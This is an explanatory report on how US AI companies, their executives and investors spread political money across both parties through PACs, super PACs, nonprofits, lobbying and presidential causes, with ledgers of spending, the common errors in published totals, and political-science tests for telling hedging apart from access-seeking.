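# How AI companies spread political influence across parties and what it predicts for regulation

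## The ways companies can pay for political influence, and what has to be judged

US artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their executives and their investors became major political donors in 2025 and 2026. They pay lobbyists to talk to Congress, fund advertising for and against candidates, and give to causes that the president favours. Much of this money reaches both Democrats and Republicans. Lawmakers are meanwhile deciding which rules AI companies must follow. Several states have passed laws that require AI developers to publish how they manage risks. In Congress, members of both parties wanted some kind of law, but the effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

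Giving to both parties may be a hedge against either one winning, but it may also be a way to build the support a bill needs. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a total neither party has held since early 2010, so anyone who wants a federal AI law needs supporters in both parties. Election law also affects how donors spread their money, because a donor who can give each candidate only a few thousand dollars tends to make many small gifts, while a donor with no limit can put millions into one race.

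### Gifts to candidates and parties

Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own funds to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. A company that wants to give directly must set up a corporate PAC (political action committee), a separate fund that employees fill with voluntary gifts. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers federal campaign finance law, lets such a fund ask only a limited group of people for money. In return, as the FEC explains, the fund may give to candidates and plan its spending with them. Executives and investors can also give in their own names. The FEC's *Contribution limits* sets these ceilings for the 2025–2026 elections:

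| Recipient | One person | An established corporate PAC |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| Another ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| A party's state and local committees, combined | $10,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year | $15,000 a year |
| Each special account of a national party committee | $132,900 a year | $45,000 a year |

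A corporate PAC can normally give one candidate up to $10,000 over a campaign, and an executive can give up to $7,000, because the primary and general elections count separately. A competitive Senate race costs tens of millions of dollars. Gifts of this size can earn goodwill but will hardly ever change who wins.

Party committees can take far more. Each party's main national committee, Senate committee and House committee have separate limits and special accounts for things like legal disputes and buildings. By giving the maximum to every committee and account, an executive could contribute a little over $1 million a year to each party. These gifts became more useful to candidates on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures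 unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that the limits on gifts to candidates, disclosure and a rule against steering party gifts to a chosen candidate already guard against corruption. The ruling did not change the gift limits in the table, as the law firm Covington notes in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

Candidates, parties and PACs report their donors to the FEC, which publishes the reports. For gifts above $200, the reports list the donor's employer, so anyone can match an executive's personal giving to a company.

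### Super PACs

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not contribute to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In Citizens United v. FEC, decided on January 21, the Supreme Court ended the bans on independent election spending by corporations. Spending is legally independent if it pays for an advertisement that calls for a named candidate's election or defeat and nobody has arranged the advertisement with the candidate. The Court kept the disclosure rules, and the FEC notes that the ban on corporate contributions to candidates also survived.

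The second case, two months later, concerned SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool its members' money for independent advertisements. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government could not cap gifts to a group that only spends independently. The court reasoned that the government may limit gifts only to prevent corruption, and that Citizens United had treated independent spending as posing no such danger. These groups are now called super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, disputes the premise that independent spending does not corrupt. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), also from the center, argues that a super PAC's spending can decide who is able to run at all, and later how a winner votes on bills that the donors oppose.

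Super PACs must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year. They may take money from individuals, companies and unions, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists exceptions, including foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors. An AI company with a federal contract therefore cannot fund a super PAC itself, though its founders and investors can.

Two rival networks of super PACs now spend on AI policy. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Public First has donors linked to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network has one arm for each party. Leading the Future runs American Mission for Republicans and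 Think Big for Democrats, and had moved $10 million to each by mid-2026, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026). Public First runs Defending Our Values for Republicans and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats. Separate arms let a network address each party's primary voters under a different name.

### Nonprofits, lobbyists and presidential causes

A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some election work as long as elections are not its main purpose. It can accept gifts of any size and need not disclose its donors, which is why critics call such funds "dark money". Leading the Future planned from the start to pair its super PACs with 501(c)(4) groups that would draft policy, score legislators' votes and run publicity campaigns. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the opposing Public First PACs, does not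 disclose its donors, as CNBC reported in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action and said the group may use them only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). This condition applies only to Anthropic's money, so the nonprofit can still spend other donors' gifts on elections. A large gift that covers its policy work may also free up more of the other donors' money for campaigning.

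Lobbying means paying people to persuade officials, and the law does not limit how much a company can spend on it. Lobbyists must register, and every three months they or their employers must report the sums, the topics and which parts of government they contacted. They do not have to report which side they argued, so a company can lobby on an AI bill all year without the public record showing whether it wanted the bill stronger or weaker. Lobbyists also collect contributions from other people and pass them to a campaign together, which is called bundling. The campaign must name the lobbyist once the total passes $23,300, according to Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*.

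Companies may also give unlimited amounts directly to a president's inaugural committee, which must report its donors to the FEC. Earlier presidents chose to cap these gifts, but Donald Trump dropped that custom after the 2024 election, and AI companies joined the donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Inaugural gifts come after the vote, so they cannot be attempts to change the result. Gifts to a president's building projects are harder to trace. Private donors, including technology companies, are paying for the ballroom that Trump began building at the White House in 2025. Election law does not cover such gifts, and the public learns of them mainly when the White House, a donor or a reporter names the giver.

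### Words for motives and outcomes

*Hedging across parties* means giving to both sides before an election to have a friend in office whoever wins, as when a small-town builder gives to both candidates for mayor. *Access-seeking* means giving to whoever holds power in order to be heard, whatever their ideology. A builder seeking access waits until after the election, gives only to the sitting mayor to get a meeting, and switches to the successor when the mayor loses. Over ten years the two builders' records could look alike, since both would show gifts to each party. They would differ in when the gifts were made and whether losing candidates also received money.

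*Hedging across policies* means supporting both stricter and looser rules through different channels, so that no outcome hurts the company badly. A builder does this by paying dues to one association that lobbies for a tougher fire code and to another that lobbies against it. The builder might still give to only one party.

A donor may also follow an *electoral strategy*, spending to change who wins and therefore who writes the rules. For example, a builder might fund a challenger who has promised to rezone the riverfront. *Deterrence spending* is heavy spending against one politician so that others avoid the same position. If the builder pays for a month of leaflets against the one councillor who proposed a building freeze, other councillors who see them may avoid supporting a freeze, even if that councillor keeps their seat. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political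 money, told Michigan Public that sending this kind of message to other candidates is a major purpose of the AI super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

*Regulatory capture* means that rules or their enforcement repeatedly serve the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's own efforts. A town's building inspectorate is captured if builders lobby their friends onto the inspection board and the board keeps approving houses with bad wiring. Every part of the definition has to hold. A building code that builders like isn't a sign of capture if it also keeps houses safe, and neither is a single careless inspection.

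*Strictness* is how much a rule makes a company do that it would not have done anyway, and how likely a breach is to be punished. A law requiring smoke alarms is not strict if every builder already installs them, whereas a law requiring sprinklers is strict if builders would otherwise leave them out and inspectors fine those who do. *Durability* is how long a rule stays in force and enforced without being repealed, overridden or weakened. The sprinkler law is durable if inspectors still check for sprinklers ten years later under a different mayor, but not if the town has dismissed the inspectors and merely left the law on the books. Strictness and durability can conflict, because nobody has a reason to repeal a rule that imposes no burden.

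One way to end a local rule is *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states can add to. It can also be temporary. A draft AI bill that members of both parties put forward in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

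### What the two AI camps want

Leading the Future wants one light set of national AI rules in place of differing state laws. Its leaders have ties to both parties. Zac Moffatt runs a firm that works for Republican campaigns, and Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. In their launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. They also argue that a national framework would create jobs. Vlasto told CNBC that the matter is urgent because the technology is young but spreading quickly. He denied that the group opposes state laws as such and pointed to New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the group backed after the governor negotiated weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties.

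Public First wants stronger safeguards, and wants states to be free to keep or exceed them unless Congress passes a serious federal standard. It too has a leader from each party, the former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Carson argues that powerful AI brings large benefits and large dangers, and that companies should not release it without government involvement. He also has a political aim, that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The group's other priorities include more openness from AI companies and controls on exports of AI chips (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). Anthropic itself goes further and asks for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models.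 Yet Carson also told CNBC that, given a comprehensive federal law, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Both camps accept some rules, and both want protection for children online. They disagree mainly over how much a federal law must require before it can override state laws.

### The steps

It takes five steps to judge whether AI companies are hedging with their political spending and what that spending means for safety rules. The steps are the same for companies that ask for stricter rules and those that ask for lighter ones.

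1. Record the money: who gave, through which channel, to whom and when.
2. Test the motive by asking what each explanation would lead one to expect, and whether the record fits.
3. Compare other industries that spent in similar ways, and look at what happened to their rules.
4. Read the AI laws themselves, including earlier drafts, to see what changed and who asked for the change.
5. Forecast how strict the rules will be and how long they will last, with odds that later events can prove wrong.

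## Putting together the spending record of AI companies

No single public file shows what an AI company spends on politics. Companies send Congress quarterly lobbying reports, political committees report their gifts to the FEC, and nonprofits file tax returns that come out long after the election. Comparing companies means combining these records in one ledger, with a line for each payment or pledge. Each line needs the date, the giver's legal name, the channel, the recipient and its party, the amount, and whether the money has been paid or only promised. Published totals are often wrong because someone left out that last detail or counted the same dollar twice as it moved from donor to advertisement.

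### Federal lobbying

Lobbying is the easiest channel to record. A company with its own lobbyists reports one figure each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. By law, this figure must include what the company paid outside lobbying firms. The table gives these figures in millions of dollars.

| Company and year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2024 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
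| Anthropic 2025 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 1.56 | 1.97 | | |
| OpenAI 2023 | | | | 0.26 |
| OpenAI 2024 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI 2025 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 1.02 | 1.20 | | |
| Meta 2025 | | | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Meta 2026 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | |
| Google 2025 | | | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Google 2026 | 2.9 | 3.57 | | |
| Microsoft 2025 | | | 2.0 | 2.4 |
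| Microsoft 2026 | 2.6 | 2.69 | | |
| Nvidia 2025 | | | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia 2026 | 1.3 | 1.25 | | |

Anthropic's figures come from LegiList, a site that republishes the filings, except for the latest, which comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous compilation. Its anonymity calls for some caution, but its last entry matches the $890,000 in OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), and its entries for early 2025 match those in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). OpenAI's first figure for 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks ties between business and government. Most of the larger companies' figures come from Axios'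 quarterly reviews, beginning with *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The first-quarter 2026 figures for Microsoft and Nvidia come from Issue One, as republished in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*.

OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before the last quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law. Issue One says Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024, when the company's own reports start. But Anthropic was already paying outside firms in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

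In 2024 OpenAI spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Anthropic. Anthropic overtook it in the spring of 2025 and has spent more in every reported quarter since, except the last quarter of 2025. So among the specialist AI labs, the one that asks for stricter rules also spends more on lobbying. But the growth in its spending may not all be lobbying for safety rules, because Anthropic also had disputes with the government that would lead a company to hire lobbyists whatever it thought about AI safety. Its spending nearly doubled in early 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). It rose again in the next quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy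 fights* (2026)).

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is over four times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent together. Amazon spent $17.89 million. Nvidia's total grew sevenfold in a year, to $4.9 million. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also lobby on taxes, trade, copyright and children's safety online, and their lobbying reports don't divide the money by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's $26 million concerned AI.

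It is harder to tell how much Elon Musk's companies spend on AI lobbying. X, his social network, reported $190,000 in lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. His AI company, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, as the Campaign Legal Center notes, and SpaceX lobbies mainly about rockets, satellites and defence contracts. A low lobbying figure for xAI would therefore be a poor measure of Musk's influence, most of which has come through election spending.

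*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. POGO's total cannot go directly into the table because it implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO seems to count additional filings, probably the reports that outside firms file about the same clients. If the companies' own reports also rose 23%, their third-quarter total would be about $5.4 million.

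The most common error in lobbying totals is counting fees to outside firms twice. A firm that lobbies for OpenAI reports what OpenAI paid it, and OpenAI must include the same payment in its own figure. Ithildin lists OpenAI's reported spending through 2025 as $5.01 million, then adds $1.94 million in fees to three firms for a "grand total" of $6.95 million. If OpenAI followed the reporting rules, that total is 39% too high. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, likewise adds $1.02 million of outside fees to Anthropic's own $3.92 million. The Washington Examiner probably made the same error, since it lists $1.1 million for Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025, when the company reported $840,000. Fees to outside firms should be added only for periods when the client filed no report of its own, as with Anthropic in 2023.

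Google's totals also differ between sources, but for another reason. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported $3.57 million and Issue One reported $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For 2025, the two published totals are $13.10 million and $16.62 million, the higher one from an Issue One report covered by Raw Story. The sources do not explain the gap, but it probably depends on which subsidiaries and outside contracts each counts. Either series can show a trend if used consistently, but a ledger that takes one quarter from Axios and the next from Issue One would show Google's lobbying rising by about half even if its spending had not changed.

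Headlines need checking against the text. The subheading of Issue One's review dates a combined $41.8 million to April through June, but the text says January through June, and only the longer period fits its figure of about $230,000 a day. Readers cannot remove every error, because, as ProPublica warns, some organisations include money that does not belong in a federal report, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

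Estimates for AI lobbying as a whole are even less precise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted anyone whose lobbying report mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The total therefore includes lobbyists for the record labels' association, which supported a bill making people liable for unauthorised digital copies of performers. The count is good evidence that AI has become a major subject in Washington, but much weaker evidence of the AI industry's own strength.

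### What the companies lobby on, and whom they hire

Some companies list their lobbying subjects in far more detail than others. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists twelve numbered bills besides the defence and budget legislation. Several, including the Chip Security Act, concern exports of AI chips. Others concern children's use of chatbots, military AI, and how companies should report AI's effect on jobs. The report also names "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" as a subject. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The two departments were new that quarter, which fits the export dispute.

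OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 lists only broad headings: AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It names no bill, though in 2024 the company cited the NO FAKES Act, the bill on digital copies of performers. The report shows that OpenAI spoke to the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments, but not which provisions it discussed.

Even a detailed list of lobbying issues leaves out which side the company took. Anthropic and Nvidia both report lobbying on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly argued for tight controls on advanced chips, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued against them. Positions on state AI laws also have to come from other sources. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among those pushing for federal law to override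 state AI laws, while Legis1 notes that Anthropic opposed the Trump administration's proposed ban on state rules. The ledger should record the source of each position, since a campaign group's summary is weaker evidence than a company's own letter on a bill.

Anthropic's lobbyists come from both parties. Anthropic (2026) named seven in its first-quarter report. According to LegiList, the three Republicans' former jobs include chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and posts in the Trump and George W. Bush administrations. Three others worked for Democrats, including one who spent more than a decade with Senator Patty Murray and then served as President Biden's liaison to the Senate. The seventh had been on the staff of the House Financial Services Committee. Anthropic added two of the three Democrats that quarter, while officials of a Republican administration were attacking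 the company.

OpenAI's early outside lobbying team at the law firm Akin Gump included a former aide to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. In the last quarter of 2024, when Trump won the presidency, OpenAI added Miller Strategies, whose founder, Jeff Miller, is a prominent Republican fundraiser. Large companies commonly hire lobbyists with ties to each party, since a lobbyist's main asset is knowing the people in an office. Such hires show that a company wants a hearing from both parties, but they are little evidence of whether it is hedging against an election.

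Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Alphabet accounted for 111. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for firms that represented two or more of the six companies, so adding up the companies' separate lists would overstate the total.

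### Gifts to elections and to the president

The next table enters the main gifts outside lobbying, with the person or company that gave the money in the first column.

| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Personal gift |
| Andreessen Horowitz's side and the Brockmans | Leading the Future | About $50 million in 2025 | Gifts reported to the FEC |
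| Leading the Future | Its Republican and Democratic arms | $10 million each | Transfer, not new money |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company gift, with a condition |
| Meta | Its own committees for state races | About $65 million | Company money |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Trump's 2025 inaugural committee | $1 million each | Company gifts |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Trump's 2025 inaugural committee | $1 million | Personal gift |
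| Elon Musk | Groups backing Trump and other Republicans in 2024 | More than $250 million | Personal gifts |

Musk's entry in the record is the largest, and nearly all of it went to one party. Unlike the other companies, Meta put corporate money into committees it controls and aimed them at state legislators, who write many of the AI rules.

Anthropic also registered AnthroPAC, an employee-funded corporate PAC that gives directly to candidates, in April 2026, and said that it would give to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year, so 200 employees giving the maximum would raise $1 million, a fortieth of what Anthropic gave Public First Action. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have run such PACs for many years and have usually split their gifts to candidates fairly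 evenly between the parties. Company PACs add very little to total spending and are useful in this record mostly because their individual gifts show which lawmakers a company wants a relationship with.

The record needs a separate column for presidential causes, because companies have funded them through both donations and legal settlements. The White House's published list of donors to its ballroom includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but omits the amounts. Trump had also sued several platforms for suspending his accounts. Meta settled for $25 million, of which $22 million was for his presidential library, and Google's YouTube settled for $24.5 million, of which $22 million was for the ballroom. These settlements ended legal claims, so they were not gifts, but they did benefit the president's projects. Recording them separately from donations lets readers weigh them.

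Some benefits that companies receive have no dollar value. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's AI advisory council, and argues that this kind of access has brought protection. The spending record can list these appointments beside the payments and show which came first, but it cannot show that the payments caused the appointments, because the government would have reason to consult the head of the largest chip company even if he had given nothing.

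### Where the totals go wrong

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and later announced that it had raised $125 million for the year. Its FEC reports for 2025 showed receipts of about $50 million. Most of the difference appears to be money that donors had promised for 2026. Recording the full $125 million as cash would make the group's 2025 receipts look two and a half times as large as they were, and would count the promised money twice once it arrived. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that supports Trump's AI policies, announced plans in 2026 to spend about $100 million. The announcement may frighten candidates, and could be partly meant to, but the record should list the $100 million as planned spending until the group reports receiving the money.

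Transfers between committees can also cause money to be counted twice. Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to American Mission and Think Big, and both reported the money as a receipt, so adding up the receipts of all three committees would count $20 million twice. Similarly, the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised partly overlaps with its PACs' receipts, because it passes money to them. Counting money only when it first enters a network avoids this problem. Spending is a separate total, taken from the committees that bought the advertisements.

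Totals from different groups cannot be added together. The Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and people such as Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits. Five months earlier, Issue One counted more than $190 million from "major tech titans" to their super PACs. Issue One's total is larger, presumably because it covers more companies, but much of the same money must be in both.

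The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, more than three times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to mid-2026. It is unclear whether to count this as OpenAI's money. Brockman is the company's president and his fortune depends on it, but OpenAI's board did not give the money, and the company's other leaders may want something different from politics. Altman's inaugural gift raises the same doubt. The safest practice is to list each gift under the person's name and job, and to give two totals for each company, one with personal gifts by its leaders and staff and one without. Gifts by Anthropic's founders or staff to Public First's committees likewise belong only in the total that includes personal gifts. A conclusion that changes with the choice of total depends on a guess about who controls the money.

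Some donors stay hidden even in the FEC's reports. The donor that a super PAC names may be a nonprofit, or a company set up shortly before the gift. Delaware, where many such companies are registered, does not require them to publish their owners. Reporters sometimes trace the owner through a shared address or a lawyer's signature. Until they do, the record should list the donor as unknown, even if many people suspect who it is. Every total for the AI industry is therefore a minimum, and the shortfall is likely to be larger for whichever side relies more on nonprofits.

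### Anthropic's gift and its condition

Anthropic's $40 million began with a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. A condition keeps this money out of elections, but critics object that money is interchangeable, so other donors' dollars can pay for the campaigning.

How far the objection holds depends on the group's other money. Suppose Public First Action has $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and wants to split it evenly between policy work and elections. It can pay for the policy work with Anthropic's gift and the election work with the rest, so its spending is the same as it would have been without the condition. The condition limits the group only if it wants to spend more than $40 million on elections. The tax rule that elections may not be its main purpose is already an obstacle to that, since lawyers usually take the rule to mean keeping election work under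 half of all spending.

The tax rule strengthens the objection, because a gift that can't be used for elections can still raise the amount a group may lawfully spend on them. With only the other donors' $40 million, the group could spend a little under $20 million on elections. Once Anthropic's $40 million pays for policy work, the group's total doubles, and so does that limit.

The objection holds only if the group would have done the same policy work anyway and other donors would have given just as much. If Public First Action started new research and advertising about AI policy because Anthropic offered to fund it, the gift paid for that work and freed no other money. The group's 2026 tax return must report political spending separately, so it will help settle the matter, but it is not due until mid-2027.

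The condition against election use may also have a legal use. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so the ban on super PAC gifts from federal contractors may apply to it. A company that forbids election use of its gift stays clear of that ban, however the group spends its other money. The $40 million therefore belongs under Anthropic in the spending record as policy advocacy, with a note that it may have freed other money for elections. Gifts to the nonprofit side of Leading the Future need the same note.

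## Why companies pay both parties, and how to tell the motives apart

A company could have several motives for giving to both Democrats and Republicans, and each would lead it to give to somewhat different people at somewhat different times. Political scientists have long used those differences to work out why companies give. Most of their research concerns corporate PACs, because public records list the date, recipient and amount of PAC gifts going back decades.

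### What each motive would look like in the record

A company that seeks access is likely to give to incumbents, especially members of the majority party, committee chairs and members of the committees that write the rules it must follow. It is likely to prefer legislators in safe seats, because they will probably still be in office in three years. When a party loses its majority or a legislator changes committee, the company's donations are likely to shift soon afterwards.

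Hedging across parties can look similar when all the money goes to incumbents. But a hedger pays before the vote, so it should give more to the minority party when that party looks likely to win, and to both candidates in a close race.

A donor with an electoral strategy should fund challengers, close general elections and open seats, where no incumbent is running. In a district that one party always wins, the money should go into that party's primary, which in effect picks the member. Such a donor has no reason to fund both sides of one race. Magee (1999), in *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates?*, found that PAC gifts to challengers had a large effect on the election but none on the challengers' positions on five issues. Gifts to incumbents did not improve their chances, and affected their decisions on only one issue. Magee concluded that PACs fund challengers to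 change election results, and that they may fund incumbents mainly for services that outsiders cannot see.

Some donors give to both parties because politicians in both parties agree with them. Donors with this motive should back Democrats and Republicans who share their view, even when those politicians are in the minority, and give nothing to a powerful committee chair who disagrees. Meisels, who studies single-issue groups, says these donors choose between electing new champions and seeking access to lawmakers who are already friendly. Such groups may matter most in primaries, where voters know little about the candidates.

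Deterrence spending should target very few politicians, and may exceed what it would take to win the race. A company seeking access would avoid such spending, because a targeted politician who wins anyway will hold it against the company.

When a company pays under pressure, the politician acts first, threatening a costly rule and dropping the threat once the company pays. Fred McChesney, a scholar of law and economics, called this *rent extraction* because the politician takes some of the company's "rent", meaning profit above what it needs to stay in business. For example, a town councillor might propose a tax on new roofs before every election, collect gifts from the builders and then shelve the tax. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) describes related theories in which legislators who control what reaches a vote threaten regulation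 or hostile oversight unless companies contribute. Under these theories, those legislators could raise a lot of money without changing policy much.

| Motive | Who gets the money | Which races | When | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access-seeking | Incumbents, especially the majority party, chairs and relevant committees | Safe seats | Steadily, moving soon after power changes hands | Large sums for challengers |
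| Hedging across parties | Both candidates in a race, or both parties' committees | Close races | Before an uncertain vote | Gifts to the other party only after it wins |
| Electoral strategy | Challengers and newcomers who agree with the donor | Close and open seats, and primaries in safe districts | Before the vote | Money for both sides of one race |
| Support for a policy position | Politicians in either party who share the position | Any | Whichever party holds power | Gifts to powerful opponents of the position |
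| Deterrence spending | Whoever runs against the target, or advertisers attacking the target | Any, including primaries | After the target takes an unwelcome position | Small sums spread over many races |
| Payment under pressure | The politician who made the threat, or a cause they favour | Any | After the threat, stopping when it ends | Gifts that began before any threat |

A single payment can fit more than one motive. Donald Trump sued Meta and YouTube in 2021, while he was out of office, and the companies settled in 2025, after he had returned to power. The timing fits payment under pressure, but companies also settle lawsuits to save legal costs, and a new president's goodwill is valuable even without a threat.

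Access is an especially hard motive to identify because outsiders seldom see a company ask for a meeting. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out that most researchers have had to assume that a group wants access, or infer it from the type of group. That study instead used the lobbying records of foreign entities. For US companies, the evidence is mostly about how donations shift when political power changes hands.

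### How corporate PACs give

The political scientist James Snyder treated campaign gifts as purchases in a market. A candidate can deliver a favour only by winning, so a promise from a likely loser is worth less than the same promise from a likely winner. In Snyder (1990), in *Campaign Contributions as Investments*, this reasoning ties together three quantities: the money a candidate raises from investors, the value of the favours promised, and the chance of winning. In its simplest form, if donors compete until a gift earns no more than an ordinary investment,

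money raised = chance of winning × value of favours promised.

Suppose two candidates for an open seat each promise an industry favours worth $500,000, and one has a 60% chance of winning. The favourite should raise about $300,000 from the industry and the other about $200,000, although perhaps no single donor gives to both. The industry's total can therefore look like a hedge when each company has backed only one candidate, so a test for hedging has to check whether the same donor gave to both candidates in the same race.

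Snyder's tests of the model on open-seat House races from 1980 to 1986 strongly supported it. A follow-up on the Senate, *The Market for Campaign Contributions* (Snyder, 1993), found that the model also worked well for "investor" PACs, the kind that companies run. It failed for ideological PACs, parties and individuals, who did not give as if they were buying favours at a price set by a candidate's odds of winning.

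Corporate and trade association PACs also give more to members of Congress who belong to the majority party. Cox and Magar (1999), in *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?*, used changes in party control, such as the Republican victory of 1994, to estimate the difference. In the House, belonging to the majority brought each member about $36,000 more from these PACs, or nearly $8 million in total for a bare majority of 218 members.

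Whether companies shift their donations before or after a change of control helps separate hedging from access-seeking. *Avenues of influence* (Bonica, 2016) reports that corporate PACs gave 65% of their money to members of the Republican majority in the 2005–2006 elections. Democrats then won both chambers, and in each of the next two cycles the PACs split their money about evenly. The 35% that Democrats received before the vote may have been partly a hedge, but PACs that were mainly hedging against a Democratic win should have moved more of their money beforehand.

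The same thing happens inside legislatures. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, combined committee assignments with campaign finance records for 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014, yielding more than 440,000 pairings of a candidate with a committee. Their difference-in-differences method compares how a legislator's receipts change after a new assignment with how receipts change for legislators whose posts stay the same. This removes the effect of a legislator's permanent traits, such as sympathy for business. Industries gave more to legislators who joined the committees that oversee them. They also gave more to legislators who gained power over committee assignments or the chamber's procedures, which Fouirnaies and Hall call seeking indirect access.

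Bonica compared two explanations for each PAC's gifts. In the investor model, gifts depend on a candidate's power and prospects, such as incumbency, majority status and the chance of winning. In the ideological model, they depend on how closely the candidate's views match the donor's. Among 1,193 corporate PACs, the investor model fitted better for 680 and the ideological model for 111, while neither fitted clearly better for the rest. Nearly all the PACs favoured incumbents and safe seats, where there is hardly any electoral risk to hedge.

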